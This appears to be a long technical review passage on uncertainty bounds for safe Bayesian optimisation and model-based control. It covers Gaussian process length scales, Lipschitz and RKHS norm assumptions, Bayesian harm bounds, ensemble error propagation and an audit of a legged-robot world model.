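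Choosing the length scale by maximum likelihood can make a Gaussian process badly overconfident when data are scarce. Suppose two noise-free test runs one unit apart give 0.5 and 0.6, in units of the prior standard deviation. The likelihood is highest at a length scale of about 10, because a nearly flat function fits two similar values well. At an input three units beyond the second run, the fitted model has a standard deviation of 0.08. If the true length scale is 1, the standard deviation should be almost 1, about twelve times larger. Functions with a length scale of 1 give two values at least this close about 9% of the time, so such errors would not be rare.

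Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) explain in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that, with few data, short and long length scales both fit the measurements. The likelihood is then nearly flat, and the length scale that maximizes it may be much longer than the true one.

More data do not always solve the problem. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a kernel that closely approximates the squared exponential, in an idealised model where a noisy signal is observed continuously. They proved that when the length scale is fitted by maximum likelihood, coverage falls to zero as the data grow for every function in a large class. Fine detail in these functions fades at a steady but moderate rate, while the kernel is suited to functions whose detail fades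 exponentially fast. The fitted model therefore smooths too much, and its intervals shrink faster than its error. Widening the intervals by a factor that grows more slowly than √(ln n), where n is the amount of data, does not help.

They checked this in an ordinary regression problem with 100 repetitions. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true value. The column for the function's highest point matters most for safety.

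| Method and number of data points | At x = 0.25 | At the function's highest point | At x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted length scale, n = 100 | 84% | 1% | 98% |
| Fitted length scale, n = 500 | 69% | 1% | 92% |
| Fitted length scale, n = 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 97% |
| Intervals widened by a factor of ln n, n = 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length scale shortened after fitting, n = 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 98% |

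A model that smooths too much underestimates peaks. If the function is a cost, a violation is most likely at its peak, where the intervals almost never contained the true value.

Hadji and Szábo propose the two repairs in the last rows. Widening the intervals by a factor of ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 data points, restored coverage but increased their average width from 0.18 to 1.25. They prefer to shorten the fitted length scale by a factor related to ln n, because the average width is then only 0.43. For a safety margin, widening the intervals is better, since those from the shorter length scale still missed the peak half the time. Each repair comes with a proof, but only for functions whose unseen fine detail resembles the detail that the data reveal. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because earlier results show that no method can guarantee coverage for functions of every degree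 of smoothness and also keep its intervals as narrow as each function allows.

Fitting fewer hyperparameters reduces the problem but does not remove it. Pion and Vazquez review a result for noise-free data where the length scale is fixed and only the overall height of the kernel is fitted. The ratio of the true error to the standard deviation can then grow with the number of data points n, but no faster than √n.

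In optimisation, the fitted model determines where to measure next, and that measurement is used in the next fit. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, point out that if the model is wrong in one region, this feedback loop can make it overconfident in exactly the region that guides its next decisions. They raise the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each measurement counts for less, which is the opposite of the cold posteriors in Bayesian neural networks. Their guarantees cover how quickly the search finds good settings, not safety, and they show that reducing the weight of the data too far stops being useful.

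Many researchers who work on safe optimisation fix the hyperparameters in advance instead of fitting them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) attributes this to reports of safety violations caused by wrong hyperparameters. It adds that it is not always clear how to determine the right values for a truly unknown function.

### Repairs and their assumptions

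Capone and colleagues cover a range of length scales instead of choosing one. They start from a prior distribution over the length scales, update it with the data, and find a lower and an upper length scale that enclose the true one with high probability. They then use the standard deviation computed with the lower one. In the example with two test runs, the likelihood barely distinguishes a length scale of 10 from somewhat shorter ones, so the lower end of the range would be below 10 and the margin would be wider.

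Their theorem assumes that the true function is a random draw from a Gaussian process of the chosen type, with length scales drawn from the chosen prior. It also requires a very large scaling factor. One part of this factor is 2‖y‖/σₙ, where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of measurements and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 measurements of typical size 1 and noise of 0.1, this part alone is 200 standard deviations. In their experiments they therefore use the usual value instead. In their notation this value is the square of the multiplier, so their bounds extend about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, and a correct normal model would miss about 16% of values.

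On data from a robot arm with 21 inputs and 850 training points, the uncertainty bounds of a standard Gaussian process with fitted hyperparameters missed 98% of the test values. Bayesian averaging over hyperparameters reduced this to 76%, and the new method reduced it to 8%. With 10,000 training points, the standard process still missed 97%. By the paper's formula, the test compares noisy measurements with a standard deviation that leaves out the noise, which raises the miss rate for every method. On house prices with 450 training points, the new method missed 35%, against 48% for the standard process. The improvement is real, but no theorem supports the margin in these experiments.

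Bogunovic and Krause make an allowance for misfit. They assume that the true function stays within a distance ε, at every input, of some function with a norm of at most B. After t measurements they increase the scaling factor from β to

β + ε√t / √λ.

With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this adds 10 to the scaling factor after 100 measurements and about 32 after 1,000. At an input that the engineers have measured t times, the standard deviation is about √(λ/t), so the extra margin is only about ε, but it can be much larger elsewhere. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) divides the inputs into regions and counts only the measurements in each region. If the 1,000 measurements fall evenly into ten regions, the addition drops from about 32 to 10.

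The formulas in both papers are designed to find good actions quickly, so they need a small change for safety. The enlarged interval covers the nearby smooth function, but the true function may differ from it by another ε, so the margin must include that ε as well. The engineers must also know ε. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not need it, but that algorithm may rely on false bounds and deliberately tries the most uncertain actions, so it can't be used when trials can cause harm.

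Another bound, which Fiedler and colleagues derived in 2021, holds if the model's kernel differs from the true one by at most a known amount for every pair of inputs. When they applied it to the case where the length scale had been too long, every function stayed within the bounds in every repetition. But a function with a norm of 2, as in their illustrated example, always stays between −2 and 2. The bounds were about 95 wide on average, so an agent that used them as its safety margin would refuse every action.

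Conformal correction leaves the Gaussian process unchanged and adjusts its intervals using its observed errors. Pion and Vazquez predict each measurement from all the others and divide the error by the predicted standard deviation. They then set the interval width from the ranking of these standardised errors instead of from the normal distribution. If 5% of the errors are larger than 3.5 in size, a 95% interval extends about 3.5 standard deviations either side of the prediction instead of 1.96. A second version fits a smooth curve with adjustable tails to the same errors, and the user can choose a deliberately wide curve.

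This method needs no assumption about the kernel, the length scale or the norm, but it guarantees coverage only on average, not at every input. It also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the measured ones, and SafeOpt violates this because it chooses each input based on earlier results. Fitting the length scale on the same data also breaks the exact guarantee. The engineers can restore it by fitting on separate data, or by refitting for every possible outcome, which takes much more computing. With fewer than 20 measurements, the 95% interval always has an infinite end, and the SafeOpt experiments above ran for only 20 steps.

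LoSBO, the method in the last row of the SafeOpt table, takes the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. Fiedler and colleagues certify a setting only if

measured value − E − L × distance ≥ h

for some setting already tested, where E is the largest possible measurement noise. With a threshold of 0, a measured value of 1, E = 0.1 and L = 2, every setting within a distance of 0.45 is safe. If L and E are correct this always holds, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process only chooses among the certified settings, so a wrong length scale can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, and β becomes a number that engineers may tune freely.

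The method gives up the proof that the search will eventually find the best reachable setting, though it found better settings than SafeOpt in these experiments. Its safety depends on L, which the researchers calculated from the true function and then increased by 10%. Nobody can do that for a real system. L is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm, since an engineer may know from physics how fast a quantity can change. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

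## Assumptions that data cannot confirm

The safety guarantees in the earlier sections all depend on an assumption about untested inputs. The assumption may be that a function's rate of change or its RKHS norm is bounded, or that the model gives some weight to the true process. Data can refute any of these, but no finite amount of data can confirm one, so engineers who rely on one need a reason beyond the data.

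### A limit on slope

A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose a cost depends on one setting between 0 and 1, the limit on the cost is 0.1, and L is 2. If a test measures a cost of zero, every setting within 0.05 of the tested one also meets the limit, so ten evenly spaced tests that all measure zero can certify the whole range.

The ten results would be the same if the cost had a spike of height 1 between two neighbouring tests. The spike would have to rise from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.05, so its slope would be at least 20. A narrower spike would be steeper and harder to find, so the data place no upper limit on the maximum slope L.

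The general reason, given by Keslin (2026) in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, is that the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs, so nobody can estimate an upper bound on it without sampling every input. Keslin instead computes a lower bound, the smallest L for which some function with Lipschitz constant L fits the measurements to within the noise. For the ten zeros, this bound is 0 because a flat line fits. Keslin proves that the bound approaches the true constant as the number of randomly chosen inputs grows, but no finite sample shows how large the remaining gap is. Tolerating a higher error rate raises the estimate because the method then treats part of the noise as slope, but this increase is unrelated to any spike the tests missed.

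*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else, and it proposes using an average slope instead. An average slope suits a method that needs good predictions on average, but a low average does not protect an agent that reaches the steep part of the function.

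Even with a correct constant, certification can require many tests. With six settings instead of one, the same certificate takes a million tests if distance means the largest difference in any one setting, and about 240 million if it means straight-line distance. Raising L from 2 to 20 to allow for the spike brings the number to 100 tests for one setting and, using the largest-difference measure, a trillion for six.

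The same kind of check appears in proofs about learned controllers. Berkenkamp and colleagues verify that a quantity resembling energy falls at every step, which means that the system settles down. They check this only at grid points and demand that the quantity fall by more than a margin, which is the largest distance from any state to the grid multiplied by

L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v,

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the energy-like quantity, the dynamics and the policy. If these are 1, 2 and 3, the multiplier is 9, and a grid within 0.01 of every state requires a fall of 0.09. If the true constant of the dynamics is 4, the requirement should have been 0.17, and nothing in the check reveals the mistake.

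Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the number of samples by dividing the state space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and sampling densely only where the safety condition is hard to meet. The standard way of dividing the space becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although newer methods handle up to 17, and they tested their algorithm on two-dimensional systems. Their guarantee is deterministic only if the constant L is correct. They consider it reasonable to assume that L is known because many methods estimate it from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

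### Estimating the slope from data

The obvious estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two measurements. Without noise, this estimate can never exceed the true constant, so any error is an underestimate, which is unsafe. An older remedy is to raise the estimate, but in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) reject such corrections as provably unreliable. They compute the slope between every pair of measurements, fit a smooth curve to the distribution of these slopes, and use the value at which the curve has almost fallen to zero as their estimate.

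This worked well on five test functions. For one whose true constant is 8.38, the average estimate was 8.97 from 100 samples and 8.51 from 500. Every estimate for every function was too high, which is the safe direction. But a moderately good sample is enough to reveal how steep these functions are. With the ten zeros, every observed slope is zero, so the fitted curve has nothing to extrapolate from.

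Their theorem has to rule such cases out. It assumes that the steepest slope lies inside the region the data cover and that the function is twice differentiable. It then bounds the probability that no pair of samples comes close to the true slope by

3 exp(−n κ δ^(2d−1)),

where n is the number of samples, d the number of inputs, δ the tolerated shortfall and κ a constant that depends on d. For a shortfall of 0.1, n must grow in proportion to 10 with one input and 100 billion with six. The shortfall also includes a term that depends on how sharply the function curves, which is itself unknown. And the theorem only shows that the largest observed slope gets close to L from below. That the final estimate lies above L is an experimental finding.

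Other guarantees cover typical inputs. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates L from noisy data and uses a result that, with 300 samples, gives a 95% chance that the estimate fails for less than 1% of the sampling distribution. A steep region can fit inside that 1%, and an agent that chooses its inputs differently from how the engineers sampled them may visit that region far more often.

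In safe exploration, the trials that supply the estimate must also be safe, as Fiedler and colleagues object, and safe trials are likely to miss the steepest slopes. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number *a* at every step. Starting at a distance of 1, after 100,000 steps the distance is about 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999 and about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. Every safe trial has *a* below 1, where performance looks almost flat, but performance worsens sharply just above 1. Chakrabarty and colleagues' assumption that the data cover the steepest region is therefore least plausible when engineers have collected the data carefully.

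### A limit on the RKHS norm

The safety bounds for Gaussian processes need an upper limit B on the RKHS norm, but measurements alone give only a lower limit. Suppose a single noise-free measurement reads 0, and the kernel is a squared exponential with a length scale of 1. One unit away, the standard deviation is 0.80. For any positive value v, some function with a norm of v/0.80 passes through the measurement and equals v at the new input. The measurement is equally consistent with B = 2, which rules out values above 1.6 there, and B = 5, which allows values up to 4.

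Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and concluded that no one can currently derive a numerical value for B, its assumed upper limit, from realistic prior knowledge except in trivial cases. Formulas based on the function's values at finitely many points give only lower limits. For many common kernels, the norm can also be expressed as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, but to calculate it an engineer would have to know how strongly the function varies at every frequency. Knowing that a motor delivers at most 50 newton-metres, for example, does not provide that information.

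They suggest that this problem has received little attention because most kernel methods require the norm to be finite but never use its value. Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because it widens the bounds. When Tokmak and colleagues set B to five times the true norm in a toy example, the algorithm could not certify any setting. An engineer also has no way to judge what counts as a large B for a particular machine.

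Limiting a function's norm is a stronger assumption than limiting its slope. With the squared-exponential kernel, a norm of B limits the slope to B/ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale. But a limit on the slope does not limit the norm, because a function that is never steep can have an infinite norm if it has a single sharp corner.

### Safety from the slope alone

Fiedler and colleagues therefore base safety on the slope in their algorithm LoSBO, whose rule for certifying settings appeared earlier. The proof takes one line. If y is the value measured at a tested setting x, E is the largest possible measurement noise and h is the safety threshold, then the true value at another setting x′ satisfies

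f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × distance ≥ y − E − L × distance,

and the algorithm certifies x′ only if the last expression is at least h. The same argument works if the noise limit varies between settings or if some other known curve, instead of a straight line, limits how fast performance can fall.

Fiedler and colleagues call the guarantee deterministic, but it is still conditional on L and E. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so the noise bound E is an assumption too. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the engineers set E = 0.3, about one measurement in 740 will overstate performance by more than E.

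Checking every point on a grid of settings also becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) describes a variant that keeps the same safety rule but replaces the grid with a local search from many starting points.

Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, also assume a known L, which they consider more intuitive than a norm limit. Instead of using a Gaussian process, they predict the performance of a setting by averaging the results of nearby tests. Their error bound is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks with more tests, where λ is the radius within which tests count as nearby. For a robot arm they set L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, so the bound can never fall below 0.875, however many tests the arm performs.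 Doubling L to be safe would double that minimum. A smaller λ would lower it, but each prediction would then use fewer tests.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it from data. After each test, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, each a sum of several hundred kernel bumps, and adjusts some of the bumps so that the function fits the measurements to within the noise. It calculates the norms of these functions, discards some of the highest, and uses the highest remaining norm as B. A neural network can raise this value, but the proof does not use the network.

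With the chosen settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% probability of being no smaller than the true norm. The algorithm may discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 functions. Combining the 90% with the 99% confidence required of the Gaussian process bound gives a safety probability of about 89%, so the theorem allows an unsafe test in up to one run in nine. This rate can be lowered, but doing so makes B larger.

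The proof depends on one assumption, that the norm of the unknown function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the artificial functions. The researchers accept that the real function is fixed by nature, that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that generating random functions therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions, and the algorithm set B too low for only 2 of them. But these functions were also sums of random bumps, and their norms lay between 1 and 10. A sum of 500 bumps with random heights between −1 and 1 has an average squared norm of 500/3, so its norm is typically about 13 before the measurements constrain it. The test functions were therefore simpler than most of the artificial functions the algorithm compared them with. A function with a norm of 40 would exceed practically all of the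 artificial ones, and B would be too low unless the measurements revealed its complexity. Tokmak and colleagues note that their random functions could have norms of up to 500, but that would require all the bumps to have full height, the same sign and the same position.

The experiments on control tasks are more informative, because the researchers did not generate those functions from the kernel. They trained controllers for six simulated machines, changed the simulation, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander, and let the new algorithm adjust the controllers. The algorithm stayed safe and improved performance in all six. SafeOpt frequently violated the constraint with a small guess for B, and mostly explored too little or stopped early with a large one. The new algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum for 30 trials, none of them unsafe. These results show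 that estimating B can work better than guessing it, but not how often the norm of a real machine's performance function would fall within the range of the norms of the artificial functions.

Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms in unsafe regions, so they also estimate separate norms for small areas around each test. This lets the algorithm explore further, but the same assumption must hold in every area. Past the last safe test, the artificial functions continue as random sums of bumps, whereas the real function may drop sharply.

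### A model that includes the truth

Bayesian methods assume that the model is well specified, meaning that the true process is among the candidates it considers. Data can refute this assumption. Suppose a model considers only two theories, that an action violates a constraint 1% of the time or 20% of the time, and gives them equal weight. The true rate is 5%, and 1,000 runs produce 50 violations. Bayes' rule then makes the model almost certain of the 1% theory, which fits less badly, so its estimate is a fifth of the true rate. But the 1% theory predicts about ten violations, and comparing that with the 50 observed shows that the model is wrong. The posterior alone does not show this, because the theories' weights always add up to one, however poorly they all fit.

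A model that passes such a comparison may still be wrong under conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose one theory holds that a car stops in v²/10 metres from any speed v, and another holds that this is true only up to 10 metres per second, above which the brakes overheat and the distance doubles. Both theories predict the same results for test runs up to 10 metres per second, so these runs never change the theories' relative weights. If the engineers considered only the simpler theory, every run would agree with their model.

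*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows exactly where a safety guarantee uses the assumption. Its method compares many theories of the world and limits the probability that an action causes harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight at any point in the run. From this it follows that

probability of harm ≤ largest value of (weight of theory × harm it predicts) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true theory).

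If δ is 0.05 and the prior weight of the true theory is 0.01, the divisor is 0.0005. To certify a probability of harm below 1%, every theory that predicts harm with certainty must have a weight below five in a million.

In the braking example, suppose the engineers give the overheating theory a prior weight of 0.1, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with 60 metres of clear road. The simple theory predicts a stop in 40 metres and the overheating theory predicts 80, so only the overheating theory contributes to the weighted harm probability, which is 0.1 × 1. Dividing this by δ times the prior weight of the true theory gives a limit of 20 if the overheating theory is true and 2.2 if the simple one is. Both limits are above 1, so they do not show that the stop is safe, and the car should not attempt it. If the engineers leave the overheating theory out, the formula gives a harm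 probability of zero. If that theory is true, the theorem does not apply because the true theory has a prior weight of zero, but the engineers cannot tell this from the calculation.

One response is to include many more theories, but each then starts with less weight, which shrinks the divisor and loosens the limit. This matters little where data can tell the theories apart, because a false theory's weight usually falls exponentially as evidence accumulates. Where data cannot, a theory that predicts harm keeps its weight and the system keeps refusing. That would be reasonable for the car, since only a fast test run or a brake inspection can settle the question. But a system whose model included every conceivable hazard would refuse almost everything.

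### Reasons from outside the data

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning always requires some assumption, so making one is not a serious objection to a method. But someone who knows the system should be able to defend the assumption, and they can often do so using physics. If a car always brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more, its stopping distance from speed v is at most v²/10. The slope of that curve never exceeds 4 metres per metre per second at speeds up to 20 metres per second, so the engineers can use L = 4 without any fast test runs.

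The table uses a single measurement, a stop in 10 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second, and ignores noise. At 20 metres per second, the true stopping distance is 40 metres.

| Assumption | Upper bound on the distance at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|
| None beyond the five networks in the ensemble example, β = 2 | 31.6 metres |
| Deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, so L = 4 | 50 metres |
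| Deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, so L = 20 | 210 metres |
| Known formula v²/10 plus an unknown error with a slope of at most 0.5 | 45 metres |

The ensemble's bound is the only one below the true distance. The third row shows how much allowing for ice loosens the bound. The last row uses known structure, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do when they split the dynamics into a physical model and an unknown error, each with its own Lipschitz constant. The measurement at 10 metres per second matches the formula exactly, so the error there is zero and can grow by at most 5 metres by 20 metres per second. An engineer can often limit this error more tightly than the whole function. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues point out most physical models become less accurate as the system moves away from its normal state, so the limit should come from someone who knows why the formula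 fails at high speed.

Overestimating a slope limit L is also always safe. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that a controller designed for too large an L is valid for the true one, but this guarantee does not extend to an L that is too small. The effect of overestimating is also easy to predict, since doubling L halves the distance that each test certifies. A slope limit is therefore a better assumption to rely on than a norm limit, even though data confirm neither.

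Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving the constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation and judging it case by case. Engineers can safely sample a simulator anywhere, even far beyond the safe region, which avoids the problem with estimating slopes from safe trials. But the simulator's constant applies to the real machine only if the simulator includes whatever makes the machine change abruptly.

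### Contacts and collisions

These arguments are weakest when objects touch. Suppose a robot arm lowers its gripper towards a table that pushes back with 100,000 newtons for every metre of compression, and the force must stay below 50 newtons. The Lipschitz constant of the force is 100,000 newtons per metre, so a reading of zero guarantees safety only for the next half millimetre. With this constant applied everywhere, the arm would need 1,000 tests to descend half a metre through empty air. An engineer who lowers the constant to make the arm useful is assuming that the arm will not touch anything as stiff as the table.

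A limit on how steeply a quantity can change may fail in a collision, because some quantities jump. A car that passes an obstacle with a centimetre to spare has a collision penalty of zero, while one that clips it may lose most of its speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a slight change in the policy can lead to drastically different behaviour in a discontinuous system, and they exclude such systems from their theory. Chakrabarty and colleagues list friction and contacts among the things engineers typically leave out of their models, so a slope limit is often hardest to justify for the unknown part of the dynamics.

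Randomness helps a little if the limit applies to the expected cost. Suppose a collision costs 100 and the car's sideways position varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The expected cost then changes smoothly with the planned path, by at most about 8 for every centimetre the path shifts sideways. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the maximum is about 40 per centimetre, so a more precise car needs a larger constant.

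Engineers who know where the surfaces are, as in a measured factory cell, can treat contact as a separate case, with a small constant in free space and a rule that limits speed near the table. This fails when an object is missing from the map, and no number of collision-free runs along other paths would reveal it.

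## Uncertainty in predicted trajectories and total cost

A budget limits the total cost of a run, but engineers usually train and test a dynamics model one step at a time. To predict the total, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, often for a hundred steps or more. The uncertainty of the total depends on the uncertainty at each step and on whether errors at different steps cancel.

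### How errors add up over a run

Suppose a model's error in the cost of each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a run has 100 steps. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. If every step has the same error, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation is 100 × 0.1 = 10. In general, for n steps with standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ between any two steps,

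standard deviation of the total = s √(n (1 + (n − 1) ρ)).

A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors gives the total cost a standard deviation of 3.3. With a predicted total of 18 and β = 2, the bound is 20 for independent errors, 24.6 for a correlation of 0.1 and 38 for identical errors. An agent with a budget of 25 accepts the action in the first two cases and refuses it in the last.

Noise mostly causes independent errors at each step, since gusts of wind, for example, change from one moment to the next. Errors from missing knowledge tend to be shared across steps. A model that overestimates tyre grip on a wet road makes the same kind of mistake at every step on that road.

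Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, derive equations for a network that runs on its own output. A simple case shows the term that matters. Suppose a model predicts that a car moves v metres per step, and its estimate of v has a standard deviation of 0.1. At each step, the variance of the car's position grows by

variance of v + 2 × covariance of position and v.

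The covariance starts at zero but grows, because if a car is ahead of its predicted position after 50 steps, the model set v too low. The standard deviation after 100 steps is 10 metres with the covariance included and 1 metre if it is left out. Adams and Venturi represent the uncertainty with a set of samples because a single normal distribution became unstable. In tests on two chaotic systems, their method tracked the uncertainty accurately for as long as the systems were predictable.

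### Carrying uncertainty forward

Engineers can propagate an ensemble's uncertainty along a predicted trajectory in several ways. Suppose five members predict costs per step of 0.05, 0.13, 0.18, 0.23 and 0.31 in every state, a standard deviation of about 0.1.

| Method | What the program does at each step | Standard deviation of the total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One member per run | Continues each simulated run with the member that started it | about 10 |
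| New member every step | Draws a member at random for each run | about 1 |
| Moment matching | Fits a normal distribution to all the runs and draws new states from it | about 1 |
| Feeding back the average | Gives every member the same input, the average of their last predictions | none, only a spread of 0.1 at each step |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) uses the first two methods. It notes that differences between members cannot compound when the program redraws the member at every step. Keeping one member per run suits a world that is unknown but does not change during the run. This method also separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because runs with the same member differ only through noise, while the averages of different members differ through missing knowledge. It does not assume that a member makes the same error at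 every step. If a member is too optimistic on wet road and too pessimistic on dry road, its errors will partly cancel over a run that includes both.

Some of the safe-learning methods described earlier allow for errors shared across steps. Vignola and colleagues require the policy to meet the budget in every sampled dynamics model, and each model simulates a whole run. Wendl and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the standard deviation at every step. Over 100 steps, penalties of 0.1 add up to 10, the same total as if the errors were identical at every step.

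By contrast, *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) draws a random ensemble member for each prediction. This understates shared errors over long runs, but the method also shortens the simulated runs when the members disagree. It needed 10 to 20 times less data than methods without a model and satisfied the constraints about as well.

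Moment matching can also hide a collision that every member predicts. Suppose half the members predict that a car drifts 1 metre to the left and half predict that it drifts 1 metre to the right, with a barrier 0.9 metres away on each side. The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre, so it puts 63% of the new states safely between the barriers.

### An audit of a walking robot's simulator

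The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, is a network that learns to simulate the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its follow-up, RWM-U, is a five-member ensemble that subtracts the members' disagreement from the reward to keep policies away from states the model has not learned to predict. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model, checked that its outputs and gradients matched those of the released code exactly, and tested the released version on its ten published episodes. These yield 20 separate trajectories, each with 368 predicted steps at 50 steps per second.

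At 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of +0.90 with the error. Errors grow during any simulated run, so a step counter also ranks them fairly well, but the disagreement ranked them better at every horizon from eight steps on.

The disagreement was far too small. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a correct normal model. To cover 68%, the standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times as large one step ahead, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368. A larger β can correct for a constant factor, but this factor grows with the horizon, so a β tuned one step ahead would be nearly five times too small at 100 steps.

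Singh found three reasons:

- The spread was already too small one step ahead, where no error has accumulated. Only 16% of outcomes lay within one standard deviation.
- The five members share one trunk, the part of the network that processes the robot's recent history, and 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. They can disagree only about what the trunk passes on. Five fully separate networks had an error-to-spread ratio about half as large at 100 steps, though they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, which may explain part of the gain.
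- The released evaluation code feeds the average prediction back to every member, so the spread never accumulates. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

The last result applies to the evaluation code. When RWM-U trains a policy, it assigns one member to each simulated robot, and Singh did not test that procedure.

Each member also predicts its own noise, and that estimate had collapsed to 1,827 times less than the error one step ahead. The training loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution, whose average is

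(mean − outcome)² + σ².

This is always smallest at σ = 0, no matter how noisy the robot is. The RWM-U paper interpreted the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness. The policy never uses this number, so the penalty is unaffected.

Rescaling partly fixed the problem. Singh fitted one multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, which is a form of conformal prediction. One-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was only 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. On episodes not used to train Singh's own models, the multipliers gave the right coverage in only 72 of 180 checks, although pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%.

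The evidence comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground and one simulated dataset, and the audit trained no policy. Nobody knows whether the released model had trained on the same ten episodes. If it had, its long-horizon results probably look better than they would on new episodes, since Singh's own models looked better calibrated at 100 steps on their training episodes than on new ones. The exact factors may not hold for other systems, but shared trunks and averaged inputs would shrink the spread in any ensemble that uses them.

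A later paper, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), did train policies. In one five-member simulator, whose members disagreed more than those of the released model, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode after one step. Singh traced part of that simulator's weakness to two training mistakes, but the result shows that the size of a penalty can matter as much as its ranking.

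### Recalibrating a dynamics model

In 2019, Malik and colleagues used held-out data to correct dynamics models. Their agent refits the correction after each round of data collection and applies it at every simulated step. They prove that, with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the exact expected total reward for a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits in the long run. The same argument works for a cost.

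The theorem requires calibration on the states that the policy visits, and a new policy has no data yet, so engineers cannot rely on it to do without a margin. The theorem also holds for a model that ignores the current state, the calibrated but useless kind described earlier.

Recalibration did improve planning. In one experiment, an agent ordered perishable goods using sales data for the 100 best-selling products of a supermarket chain in Ecuador, and recalibration cut the sum of waste and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Unmet demand fell from 5.4% of goods shipped to 2.8%, but waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. The planner weighted both equally, so it counted this as an improvement, but the result would have broken a 2% limit on waste. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance with half the data that the leading earlier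 method needed. Neither experiment included a safety constraint.

The correction treats each number in the state separately. Suppose a car hits a post only if it brakes late and also drifts sideways, and a recalibrated model correctly gives each a probability of 5%. The probability of a collision is 0.25% if the two are independent, but can be as high as 5% if a wet surface causes both. The recalibrated model gives the same two probabilities in either case. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that correcting such joint predictions exactly is computationally intractable.

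Recalibrating a neural network's one-step predictions, as Ganguly and colleagues suggest, does not make its long predictions calibrated. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) therefore corrects the whole run. A second network compares the starting state, the current predicted state and the time step with recorded cases, and builds an interval from the model's errors in similar cases. This gave lower calibration error than ensembles on several simulated systems and improved planning on several control tasks. The method depends on recorded runs that resemble the new one, so it is of little use for a manoeuvre nobody has tried.

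Accuracy one step ahead can mislead in the same way. Singh compared networks trained to predict a single step with networks trained on eight steps of their own predictions. The single-step networks had 14% less error one step ahead but 2.6 times as much at 100 steps, because small errors grow in their predictions. Over two seconds, they would multiply a small error by about 3.4, while the eight-step networks would shrink it to about 0.4 of its size.

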